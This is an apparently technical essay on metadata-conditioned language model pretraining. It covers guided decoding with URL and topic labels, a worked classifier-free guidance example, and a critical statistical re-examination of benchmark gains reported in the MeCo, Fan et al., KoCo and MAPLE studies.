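Safe Beam Search is a version of beam search, in which a program keeps several partial texts in play and extends the most promising ones. It lowers the score of any partial text after which the harmfulness tag has become likely. This can catch a text that turns harmful in the middle, which a label at the front might fail to prevent. The method takes extra computation because the model has to work on several candidates at once. It also requires a model that has learned to predict its own labels. A MeCo model isn't trained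 to do this, so its predictions can't be expected to show when its text has begun to look like 4chan.

A domain name usually ties a text's topic to its style, and labels for topic and format could help separate them. A user could then, in principle, ask for an encyclopedia entry about a celebrity feud or a forum thread about beetles. Fan and colleagues found that such labels did not speed up training but were effective for steering. They also saw no clear training benefit from quality scores, so a developer would add quality labels only for control.

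All these labels take more work to get than URLs, which the crawl already collects. Someone has to run a classifier over the whole training corpus, and again for each new property. The model also learns the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier rates harmless sentences in African-American English as toxic, the model will tend to avoid that dialect whenever a user asks for "good" text.

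## Guided decoding: turning the effect of a URL up or down

Ordinary conditional inference lets a user choose the URL, and guided decoding also lets them set how strongly it affects the output. The model predicts each token twice, once with the metadata and once without, and guided decoding exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Fan and colleagues tried this on models trained with metadata, in a paper that first appeared in May 2025 and then at NeurIPS that year.

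The method works on scores. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score, which can be any number. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Guided decoding steps in before that conversion and gives each token a new score:

guided score = score without + γ × (score with − score without).

The user sets the guidance strength γ. At 0 the metadata has no effect, and at 1 the formula gives ordinary conditional inference. Values above 1 strengthen the metadata's effect further, and values below 0 push the text away from the metadata. The program picks a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to both versions of the text, and repeats.

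Suppose the prompt is "Julius Caesar was assassinated because of his", the metadata describes a fashion blog, and the next word can only be "jewelry" or "power". With invented scores, "jewelry" gets 2.0 and "power" gets 4.0 without the metadata. With the metadata, "jewelry" gets 3.5 and "power" gets 3.8.

| γ | Score of "jewelry" | Score of "power" | Probability of "jewelry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
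| 1 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 4.25 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.99 |

The label raises "jewelry" by 1.5 and lowers "power" by 0.2. Each increase of 1 in γ therefore shifts the gap between them by 1.7, which multiplies the odds of "jewelry" over "power" by about 5.5. "Power" is more likely under ordinary conditional inference, but "jewelry" overtakes it at a γ of about 1.2.

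### Counting the evidence more than once

Written with probabilities, the same rule is

P(guided) ∝ P(token | text) × [P(token | text, label) / P(token | text)]^γ.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to P(label | text, token), the probability that a text continuing with this token carries this label. A γ of 2 counts that evidence twice. Older image generators took this factor from a separate classifier, which is why the version without one is called "classifier-free guidance". *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez et al., 2023) applied the method to ordinary language models.

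When γ is above 1, the text exaggerates the tendencies of its source. In the earlier invented example, an insult had a probability of 0.0255 without a URL and 0.001 in the encyclopedia. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, a γ of 2 lowers the insult's probability to about 0.00004, far below the encyclopedia's own rate. That might be welcome, though Fan and colleagues didn't test guided decoding on toxicity. A γ of 2 also exaggerates every other tendency of the source, including its choice of subjects.

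Guided decoding can also promote very odd words. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.00001 without the label and 0.001 with it. It is a poor choice either way, but the label makes it 100 times more likely, so at a γ of 2 its weight before rescaling is 0.00001 × 100² = 0.1. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore added a threshold that excludes tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and reported modest gains from it.

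### Training one model to predict both ways

Guided decoding needs good predictions from the same model with and without metadata. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights for both, on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that a classifier selected for educational value. Two new special tokens mark where the metadata begins and ends. They enclose metadata in 90% of the documents and nothing in the other 10%. The documents without metadata are mixed in throughout training, whereas MeCo puts them at the end. As in MeCo, the loss excludes the metadata tokens. When a document is too long for one 4,096-token sequence, its metadata is repeated at the start of each piece.

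They trained separate models for different kinds of metadata. One was given each page's full URL. Another was given a topic and a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", which classifiers had chosen from 24 options each, giving 576 combinations. A third was given a score for educational quality from 0 to 5. As *Beyond URLs* explains, FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score at least 3, so the score can only separate good pages from slightly better ones.

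A standard model can use guided decoding without having been trained on empty metadata. Sanchez and colleagues point out that language models can already predict text with or without a given opening, so the user can drop the prefix for the second run. They got better results this way from several families of ordinary models. An improvement under guided decoding therefore doesn't by itself show that Fan and colleagues' metadata training helped.

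### Paris and Caesar

Fan and colleagues gave their URL-trained model the opening "Paris is known for" and guided it with three different URLs. With medicalxpress.com, a medical news site, the continuation praises 150 years of medical excellence and credits the city with discovering insulin, HIV and X-rays. With nytimes.com, it is a numbered list that describes Paris as big, beautiful, rich and old. With reddit.com, it lists the food, fashion, nightlife and cinema, then becomes chatty and describes a community of actors called "REDdit".

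The medical URL clearly changed the subject, and the Reddit URL changed the tone. The *New York Times* sample is less convincing. Fan and colleagues call it factual and formal, but it reads more like a school exercise than a newspaper, perhaps partly because the model was trained only on pages that had passed a filter for educational value.

The topic label had a highly visible effect, and the format label had a subtler one. Given the topic "entertainment" and the format "Spam/Ads", the model advertised the fairs at "Les Demoiselles d'Avignon", which is a painting by Picasso.

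The Caesar example uses labels for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, with the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At a γ of 0, the reason given is that he was trying to become king. At 1, it is that his assassins feared his power, but the next sentence is about tunics. At 2, the reason is his taste in makeup, and at 4 it is that he wore too much jewelry. A γ of −2 gives a sensible answer again, that he had killed too many people and become too dangerous.

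Early choices matter a lot because every chosen token is added to both versions of the text. Once "makeup" has been chosen, more text about makeup becomes more likely in the run without the label too. Strong guidance at the start can therefore have a lasting effect on the text even if the label's own influence fades. Deep into a long document, the two runs may hardly differ, and γ then has little effect because it multiplies the difference between them.

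Negative values seem to be less useful. In *Context Steering*, He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of guidance to ordinary chat models, using descriptions of the user, such as "I am a toddler", instead of a source. Pushing away from a description had a less noticeable effect than pushing towards it. They suspect this is because the opposite of a description often has no clear meaning. The opposite of a source, such as a fashion blog, is also hard to define.

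Contrasting two labels might work better for a user who wants a source's style without its topics. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a small model on film reviews labelled with codes for positive and negative sentiment. Text generated directly from this model tended to turn into a film review, whatever the prompt. They then guided a larger model with the difference between the small model's predictions under the two codes. Whatever the codes had in common cancelled out, leaving mostly the sentiment, which carried over to other kinds of text. By the same logic, contrasting a polite forum's URL with an abusive forum's might steer a model away from abuse without steering it away from forum writing. Fan and colleagues contrasted their metadata only with empty metadata.

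### The judged comparison

Fan and colleagues had the models continue 50 openings on health and 50 on history for 64 tokens each. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The standard model received the same metadata as plain text. They set γ to 1.5 after comparing GPT-4o's scores at several strengths, so the guided runs used a setting tuned to its ratings.

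| Subject and metadata | Model | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | Change from 0 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, medicalxpress.com | Conditioned | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 | +0.51 |
| | Standard | 7.98 | 7.79 | 8.12 | +0.14 |
| Health, topic and format | Conditioned | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | +1.06 |
| | Standard | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 | −0.09 |
| Health, quality score 5 | Conditioned | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | +0.49 |
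| | Standard | 8.37 | 8.22 | 8.09 | −0.28 |
| History, britannica.com | Conditioned | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 | +1.03 |
| | Standard | 4.88 | 5.60 | 6.45 | +1.57 |
| History, topic and format | Conditioned | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | +1.80 |
| | Standard | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 | +0.85 |
| History, quality score 5 | Conditioned | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | +1.09 |
| | Standard | 5.52 | 5.68 | 7.04 | +1.52 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that conditioned models are easier to steer. The table supports this for topic and format labels. On health, the conditioned model gained about a point while the standard model dropped slightly, and on history, the conditioned model gained about twice as much as the standard model. The results for URLs are mixed. The conditioned model gained more with medicalxpress.com, but the standard model gained more with Britannica's URL (1.57 points against 1.03), although it started lower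 and still finished slightly behind.

The scores seem to vary more than the reported standard deviations, which are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 over three runs with different random seeds. The standard model without metadata appears three times for each subject, and those three scores should measure the same thing. They are 7.98, 7.75 and 8.37 for health, and 4.88, 5.19 and 5.52 for history, a spread of more than 0.6 for each subject. The Britannica comparison starts from the lowest history score, 4.88. Measured from the average of the three history scores instead, the standard model's gain is 1.25 rather than 1.57. With the same correction, the two models are about 0.2 apart with Britannica's URL and about 0.4 apart, in the other direction, with the medical one. Gaps this small are weak evidence of a real difference. With topic and format labels, the corrected results still put the conditioned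 model ahead by 1.4 points on health and 1.0 on history, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Labels might do better than URLs here for at least two reasons. Each of the 576 label combinations appears many times in 100 billion training tokens, while most full URLs appear only once or a few times. Training with metadata also adds more when the label is unfamiliar. The standard model had already learned a lot about Britannica from ordinary web text, but probably few of the pages it was trained on open with "Topic: History, Format: Knowledge Article".

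Ordinary conditional inference (γ = 1) had almost no effect on the conditioned models' scores. Raising γ from 0 to 1 changed them by between −0.12 and +0.31, and nearly all of the improvement came from raising it further to 1.5. So if these URLs made the text more like its source at γ = 1, the judge's scores didn't reflect it.

The judge's instructions do not ask whether a text resembles Britannica. A high score means that the text is good, and guided decoding could improve a text without making it resemble the chosen source. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens, somewhat as a lower temperature does (though it also changes their order). This can make a small model more coherent whichever URL is used. The comparison did not include models run at a lower temperature without a URL or guided with an unrelated one, so it does not show how much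 of the gain depends on the chosen URL.

The judge may also have rewarded detail. One prompt was about common causes of balance problems in older people. The unguided continuation begins with "falls", which is more a result than a cause, and the judge gave it 5.5. The guided one lists changes in the inner ear, medication, Parkinson's disease, stroke and vitamin B12 deficiency. The judge gave it 9.0 and called it the "most comprehensive and informative". It is clearly the better answer, but comprehensiveness wasn't one of the four criteria.

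### What guided decoding costs

Guided decoding runs the model twice for every token, and He and colleagues measured about twice the usual computation. A user could instead spend that computation on a model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two options for ordinary models on nine tasks. They found no significant difference on five, and each option did better on two of the other four. Guidance needs less memory than the larger model, because both runs use the same weights. A smaller model can also supply the contrast. Krause and colleagues guided a model of 1.5 billion weights with one of 345 million, which raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

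Perhaps partly for this reason, the method remains uncommon in text generation. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard in image generators but rarely used with language models. The paper adds that the method doesn't reliably improve models that answer questions about images.

Guided probabilities are also no longer calibrated. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 0.43 come next about 43% of the time. Training pushes a model towards this for text with and without metadata. In the Caesar example, 0.12 is an estimate for web pages in general and 0.43 for fashion blogs, but the 0.80 at a γ of 2 isn't an estimate for any kind of page. Fan and colleagues therefore tested only ordinary conditional inference, not guided decoding, on their question benchmarks, which compare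 the probabilities of possible answers.

Uncalibrated numbers can still rank answers well. With γ set to 1.5, Sanchez and colleagues raised the score of LLaMA-7B, an ordinary base model, from 73.6% to 81.3% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, its score fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and three larger LLaMA models also scored lower. This may be because guidance makes a model rely more on the prompt, which helps when the prompt contains the answer but does little when the model has to recall a fact.

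The most serious drawback of guided decoding is that it can make false statements fluent. The Paris text lists insulin and X-rays in the confident tone of a medical news site, although insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. The model also makes things up without guidance. At a γ of 0, it wrote that Caesar fled to Greece to escape the Roman legions. Guidance adds errors that suit the label, and these may be harder to notice because they match what the reader expects from such a source. The damage can be small at moderate strengths. He and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6% at a setting equivalent to a γ of 4, and that numerical problems typically began at about 5.

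Letting the program choose the strength doesn't solve this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examines a decoder that uses the same formula to make a model rely more on a passage supplied with a question. The decoder raises γ when the passage changes the model's predictions more. When the passage was wrong, γ averaged 0.345 above 1 on questions where the model knew the right answer without it and 0.343 above 1 where it didn't. The decoder was the strongest method in the comparison when the passage was right and among the weakest when it was wrong. Choosing γ this way would have the same problem with a fashion label on a question about Caesar, because the size of the label's effect on the predictions doesn't show whether it suits the question.

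## Question benchmarks: does a fitting URL raise accuracy?

Gao and colleagues used ten sets of questions to test whether a suitable URL helps a model pick correct answers. The answers are checked against a key, which is a firmer standard than a judge's rating. The URL made little difference when the prompt already contained worked examples. Without examples, one score rose by six points, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from metadata conditioning.

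### How a base model takes a test

The testing program picks a base model's answer by comparing probabilities instead of having the model write one. It uses one of two formats. In the cloze format, the program places each possible answer after the question in turn and picks the one with the highest probability. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters.

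Gao and colleagues ran both formats on every set and kept the better score. They also adjusted the probabilities differently depending on the set, for instance to keep a common phrase from being chosen just because it is common. Since they report only the better score, a URL could raise it just by making one of the formats work better.

### Nine invented addresses for ten sets

Gao and colleagues made up a URL to suit each benchmark. The two ARC benchmarks, both made up of school science questions, share www.sciencestudyquiz.com, so there are nine URLs in all. CommonsenseQA got www.quizsmart.com and TruthfulQA got www.factcheckfun.com. The team chose the URLs without trial and error, which makes the results more credible, because trying enough URLs will turn up one that scores well by luck.

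The standard model and the conditioned model received the same URLs, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science.

| Question set | Standard, no URL | Standard, with URL | Change | Conditioned, no URL | Conditioned, with URL | Change |
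|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.1 | 36.1 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | 73.8 | −1.3 | 75.7 | 74.2 | −1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.7 | 42.4 | −0.3 | 44.1 | 44.6 | +0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 66.1 | +1.3 | 63.8 | 65.2 | +1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 66.7 | 66.6 | −0.1 | 67.3 | 67.6 | +0.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.0 | 46.2 | +0.2 | 51.2 | 51.6 | +0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 35.2 | 37.1 | +1.9 | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
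| Average of all ten | 55.7 | 55.8 | +0.1 | 56.7 | 57.2 | +0.5 |

On average, the URL raised the conditioned model's accuracy and barely changed the standard model's. However, the two largest gains, on TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, were about the same size in both models, and so was the loss on ARC-Easy. The URL's effect on these three sets therefore did not depend on metadata conditioning.

Most of the gap between the averages comes from the three sets missing from the table: PIQA (everyday physical tasks), Social IQA (social situations) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Judging from the averages, the conditioned model gained about two points over these three sets together, and the standard model lost about one.

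### How much of this could be chance?

A score on 1,000 questions, the number Gao and colleagues sampled for each set, is only an estimate of how the model would do on an endless supply of similar questions. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. With p near 0.5 and n at 1,000, this comes to about 1.6 percentage points.

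The standard error is smaller when the same model answers the same questions with and without a URL, because only answers that switch between right and wrong affect the comparison. If u wrong answers become right and d right answers become wrong, the standard error of the change in the number of correct answers is about √(u + d). For example, if a URL switches 100 answers in a set of 1,000, the standard error is 10 questions, or 1 percentage point. For an average over ten such sets, it is about 0.3 points.

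On that assumption, the conditioned model's gain of 0.5 is between one and two standard errors. It gained about 0.4 more than the standard model, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.45, so the five-shot test is too small to show that metadata conditioning made the URL more useful. The real share of changed answers could be lower than one in ten, but it would have to be around 2% for a difference of 0.4 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

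Scores also vary between training runs. Gao and colleagues finished training the standard model three times, each time on different text, and without any URL it scored 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4 on CommonsenseQA. That 1.7-point spread is larger than the gain from the URL in either model.

### The test without worked examples

Gao and colleagues then removed the worked examples to make the URL's effect easier to see, and compared two real sites, www.factmonster.com (a trivia and reference site) and boards.4chan.org. They ran this test on the conditioned model and report results for four question sets. The last column of the table gives the same model's five-shot scores without a URL.

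| Question set | No URL | boards.4chan.org | www.factmonster.com | Five examples, no URL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| Average of these four | 54.0 | 52.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 |

The 6.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA is too large to attribute to the choice of questions. Even if the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of their difference would be only 2.2 points. The 1.1-point gain on ARC-Easy would be distinguishable from chance only if the URL had changed fewer than about 32 of the 1,000 answers, and the same is true of the 1.1-point loss on CommonsenseQA with 4chan's URL. The 4.0-point gain on OpenBookQA is suggestive but could be luck, because the test has only 500 questions and the gain amounts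 to 20 more correct answers.

All eight changes go in the expected direction, though, and pooling the four sets reduces the noise. Factmonster's URL raised average accuracy across the sets by 3.5 points, and 4chan's lowered it by 1.7. If the samples were separate, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the gain looks real and the loss is more doubtful.

4chan's address is known for abuse, but it lowers accuracy only slightly because the program offers the model only a few possible answers to each question, and none of them is an insult. Even if the address makes insults a hundred times more likely, that has no direct effect on which of the listed answers ranks highest.

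#### Which address earned the six points?

In their introduction, Gao and colleagues attribute a 6-point improvement on zero-shot commonsense questions to factquizmaster.com, an invented address. Their results show that gain for factmonster.com, a real site. They may have confused the two similar names, or the introduction may refer to a run that they left out of the results. The abstract of the version that ICML published still uses factquizmaster.com as the example of better performance on common knowledge.

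The five-shot test used the invented address for OpenBookQA. With it, the conditioned model's score rose from 51.2 to 51.6, which is two more correct answers out of 500, and the standard model gained one. So the paper's detailed results contain no large gain for factquizmaster.com. The difference between real and invented addresses matters to anyone who wants to invent one, since the model may have seen many pages from the real trivia site during training.

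#### The missing standard model

The paper gives no zero-shot scores for the standard model with either URL, so we can't credit the 6.2-point gain to metadata conditioning. In the five-shot test, the standard model gained almost as much on CommonsenseQA as the conditioned one did. It might have gained six points in the zero-shot test too, or fewer, or none. Gao and colleagues already had the standard model and the questions, so the comparison would have taken very little extra work.

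### Better information or a clearer format?

Worked examples mostly show the model that a short, conventional answer follows each question. They give it no facts about the question it has to answer. On CommonsenseQA, five examples raised the conditioned model's score by 9.1 points, from 54.7 to 63.8. Factmonster's URL alone raised it by 6.2 points, about two thirds as much. On ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, the model scored slightly higher with the URL than with the examples.

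If a URL can provide most of the accuracy gain that five examples provide, it probably works largely the same way, by making quiz-like text more likely. The mixture formula shows how this can turn a wrong answer into a right one without adding any knowledge. As an invented example, suppose the question "Where would you keep milk?" has two possible answers, "refrigerator" and "cow". In a quiz, "refrigerator" follows with probability 0.40 and "cow" with 0.01. In idle chat, where people make jokes, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.06.

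If the model's belief that the text is a quiz is 0.1, then

- "refrigerator" gets 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049;
- "cow" gets 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.055.

The program marks the answer wrong. If an address raises the belief to 0.5, "refrigerator" gets 0.205 and "cow" gets 0.035, and the program marks the answer right. The model already associated milk with refrigerators before the address was added. Five worked examples would raise the same belief, which would explain why an address adds so little when the prompt already includes them. On the four sets in the last table, adding the invented addresses to the five-shot prompts raised the conditioned model's average only from 58.7 to 58.9.

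The site's reliability may also contribute. The comparison with 4chan can't settle this, because 4chan is both less reliable than a trivia site and less like a quiz. A better test would use sites that differ from the trivia site in only one respect, such as an encyclopedia, which is reliable but not a quiz, or a joke-quiz site, which has unreliable answers. If the encyclopedia's URL produced most of the six points, reliability would be the better explanation.

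### Real URLs and other labels

Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on the three conditioned models from their guided-decoding experiments. They used nine question sets, with five worked examples each. Eight were also among Gao and colleagues' ten, and the ninth was LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. Fan and colleagues chose fitting metadata by hand. The URL for CommonsenseQA and both ARC sets was again factmonster.com, and for Social IQA they used a Reddit forum on social science.

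| Metadata in training and at test time | Average without it | Average with it | CommonsenseQA without it | CommonsenseQA with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 47.8 | 48.3 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 |

The gain of 0.5 from URLs equals the conditioned model's gain in the MeCo test, although the corpus, addresses and testing software differed. Seven of the nine scores rose, one stayed the same and one fell. This makes it more likely that a small gain is real. With worked examples in the prompt, factmonster.com added only 0.9 points on CommonsenseQA, which also fits the idea that the examples had already given the model most of the help the URL would provide.

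Topic and format labels raised the average by more, 0.8 points, but much of that came from CommonsenseQA, where the conditioned model scored low without its label. The standard model scored 45.1 on that set without any metadata. The model trained with topic labels scored 42.6 without its label and 46.0 with it, so most of its gain closed the gap to the standard model. The model trained with quality scores was still behind the standard model on that set even with its label.

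For LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, Fan and colleagues used the URL of wikiHow, a site of practical instructions. Despite the poor fit, LAMBADA showed the largest gain of the nine question sets, from 30.8 to 32.5. A more suitable label, "Literature" and "Creative Writing", raised the topic-trained model's score by 1.4. These models may do better with any metadata than with none, because nine tenths of their training documents had some. Testing each set with an unrelated URL would show whether the fit matters, but Fan and colleagues report no such control. They also don't report standard models' scores with the same URLs and labels, so we can't tell how much the training contributed to their gains. The same is true of the zero-shot gains at Princeton.

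### A training gain that did not reappear

Fan and colleagues also trained a model with the MeCo recipe and tested it without a URL, but could not reproduce MeCo's advantage. With five examples, the model averaged 46.7%, the same as the standard model. Without examples, it averaged 46.2%, half a point lower than the standard model. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in the data and models, or in the testing software, might be responsible.

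The choice of question sets also explains much of the difference between the two results. Gao and colleagues' MeCo model led the standard one by an average of 1.0 point over ten sets, or 10 points in total. OpenBookQA accounted for 5.2 of those points and TruthfulQA for 3.3, and Fan and colleagues used neither set. On the eight sets that both teams used, the published lead averages only 0.2 points. It ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 on these sets in Gao and colleagues' other comparisons, which used three other model sizes and two other corpora. Fan and colleagues' MeCo model was 0.1 points behind on the same eight. There is little conflict between a lead of 0.2 and a deficit of 0.1 when they come from single training runs.

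The failed reproduction casts more doubt on how widely the original numbers apply than on the numbers themselves. The gain depends so heavily on two of the ten benchmarks that the average makes it look broader than it is. One of those two is TruthfulQA, where a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

URLs helped in Fan and colleagues' own training recipe, and the gain held up when the group repeated it. In *Beyond URLs*, three training runs with full URLs averaged 47.7%, a point above the standard model. With only the domain, the score was 47.2%.

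### A second look in 2026

In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) re-tested the MeCo model that Gao and colleagues released. They gave it the customised URLs from the MeCo paper and used every question in each set instead of a sample. Seven of the ten sets were the same as before, and the new ones were COPA (causes and effects), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. With the URLs, the average rose from 52.42 to 52.97.

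That gain of 0.55 is almost the same as the original 0.5. But it comes from the same weights, so it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result, and there is again no standard model for comparison. Part of the gain is also COPA's rise from 82 to 83, which appears to be a single question out of 100.

On TruthfulQA, adding the URL lowered the score slightly, from 36.33 to 36.09, whereas Gao and colleagues had measured a gain of 1.6 points. The scores without a URL also differed. What should be the same model scored 38.5 in Gao and colleagues' test and 36.33 in this one. Gao and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from other benchmarks, but TruthfulQA has only 817, so sampling can't explain the difference. Some detail of the test set-up evidently changed the score by more than the URL did.

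#### Labels for source, content and stability

Li and colleagues then trained the MeCo model on a further 8 billion tokens with a new kind of label before each document. The label gives the type of source, the type of content, and how long the information is likely to stay valid. A physics textbook might get "Source: Academic; Content: Pedagogical; Stability: Evergreen". A separate language model with 4 billion weights wrote each label from the document and its URL.

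With a label for each question set, the new model's average rose from 53.48 to 54.45, nearly twice the gain from URLs. TruthfulQA alone supplied almost 40% of that, going from 36.61 to 40.39. Li and colleagues also tried several labels on that set:

| Label | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|
| Personal post on social media, opinion, ephemeral | 34.75 |
| 4chan, opinion, ephemeral | 35.07 |
| Reddit, discussion, ephemeral | 35.35 |
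| No label | 36.61 |
| Official documentation, instructional, long-term | 37.89 |
| Official FAQ, instructional, long-term | 40.39 |

The order is what one would expect if the model had learned which sources are reliable. But the label used for the average also scored highest of the five in this table, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. Some of their other choices are hard to explain as guesses about what suits the questions. For Social IQA, which is about how people behave towards each other, the main text describes a label for media discussions, while the appendix lists official technical documentation that goes out of date. If they picked labels by their scores on the test questions, the reported gains would be somewhat too large. Gao and colleagues had avoided trial and error for this reason.

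The two best labels were the official FAQ and official documentation, and the FAQ scored 2.5 points higher. The two sources should be about equally reliable, but only the FAQ consists of questions followed by short answers, so the label's effect may come from format as well as the source's reliability. With 817 questions, the difference could also be partly chance.

Li and colleagues interpret the higher TruthfulQA score as less hallucination, meaning fewer invented or false statements. Their own training records are a reason for caution. They also trained a small standard model, with 300 million weights, from scratch. After 0.8 billion tokens, it scored 50.73 on TruthfulQA and 20.15% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. By the end of training, its CommonsenseQA score had risen, but its TruthfulQA score had fallen to 43.42.

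A model that had learned almost nothing beat the one with the best label by ten points. This is probably because this version of TruthfulQA measures the share of probability that falls on true answers rather than false ones, and a model with no preference puts about half on each. Training then makes popular falsehoods more probable. A label could raise the score by making true answers more likely or merely by weakening the model's preferences, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

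### Choosing an answer and writing one

A user who puts a reliable site's URL before a prompt usually wants the model to write true sentences, and accuracy on these benchmarks is a weak guide to whether it will. Scoring compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. If the right answer has a probability of 0.02 and each wrong one has 0.01 or less, the model is marked correct. Text sampled from the same model would give the right answer about once in fifty attempts, and most of the other attempts would give something that isn't on the list.

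Free text also contains many claims that no one asked about. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, a paragraph of ten claims has only a 35% chance of being entirely right. The user can't tell which claims are weak. In a benchmark question, someone has already chosen the one point to test and included the correct answer among the options.

Several of the benchmarks don't test factual knowledge. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how a description would usually continue, and WinoGrande tests its handling of pronouns. CommonsenseQA, where a URL had its largest effect, tests everyday associations. A model can improve on all of these and still make up facts.

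Accuracy on question benchmarks and accuracy in free text can diverge widely. The URL-trained model that gained half a point from fitting URLs also credited Paris with the discovery of insulin under guided decoding. Testing whether a URL makes free text more accurate would require sampling, say, several hundred short biographies under each of several URLs and checking every claim. The test would also have to count the claims, because a vague biography contains fewer errors simply by stating fewer facts.

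## Controlled comparisons with plain prompting and instruction tuning

When a conditioned model does better with a URL in its prompt, both its training and the extra words in the prompt may contribute. Separating these effects requires two models that differ only in whether they were pretrained with metadata, each tested with and without metadata in the prompt. The change in the standard model's performance when metadata is added to the prompt shows the effect of the words alone, while any difference between the two models under the same prompt comes from training.

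Comparing a conditioned model given a URL with a standard model given none combines the effect of the training with the effect of the URL in the prompt. Gao and colleagues make this comparison when they report a total improvement of 1.5 points on their ten question sets. The conditioned model was already 1 point better before they added a URL to the prompt.

### A test with all four combinations

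Mukherjee and colleagues tested all four combinations in their MAPLE study. They trained every model on 41.9 billion tokens from the NOW corpus of English-language online news, which held about 27 million articles from 18 countries on four continents after filtering. The two models in each pair differed only in whether a header with the URL, country and continent appeared above each article.

Their benchmark, LocalNewsQA, has 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 of the countries. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drafted the questions, and automatic checks kept those whose answers had support in web sources. Of these questions, 17,000 name the country. The other 1,700 don't, and each has a correct answer that differs between two countries. Three people reviewed 100 questions, and a majority accepted each of the 50 that named the country and 46 of the 50 that didn't.

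One question of the second kind says that a province is expanding full-day kindergarten and asks what the two-year programme is probably called. The answer is "JK-SK" for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States. (The word "province" already hints at Canada, so the question isn't perfectly neutral.)

The score of an answer is the average log-probability of its tokens. For each pair of countries A and B, let

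m = score(right answer for A) − score(right answer for B).

The model switches if m is positive when the prompt names A and negative when it names B. A model that prefers "JK-SK" with both prompts is right about Canada but doesn't switch. Without a label, the two prompts are identical, so the switching rate must be zero.

The last column of the table comes from another test in the same study, in which Mukherjee and colleagues measured perplexity on 1,000 unseen news articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The test used an extra pair of models with 1 billion weights and a slightly different architecture.

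| Model | Metadata in the prompt | Switching rate, 1 billion weights | Switching rate, 3 billion weights | Perplexity on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 0% | 0% | 9.97 |
| Conditioned | No | 0% | 0% | 10.45 |
| Standard | Yes | 6.04% | 21.36% | 9.85 |
| Conditioned | Yes | 7.78% | 24.13% | 9.33 |

The prompt accounts for most of the switching. The standard model had never seen a header in training, yet its switching rate was 78% of the conditioned model's at 1 billion weights and 89% at 3 billion. Training with metadata raised the rate by 1.74 percentage points at 1 billion weights and 2.77 at 3 billion, or about 30 and 47 of the 1,700 pairs.

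All of these rates are low. A model choosing at random between two answers under each label would switch correctly in 25% of pairs and switch the wrong way in another 25%. The trained models do no better because they mostly keep the same preference under both labels. A stricter measure requires the right answer to beat all three alternatives under both labels. The conditioned model met this standard for 1.9% of pairs at 1 billion weights and 8.8% at 3 billion.

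#### How firm are the two gains?

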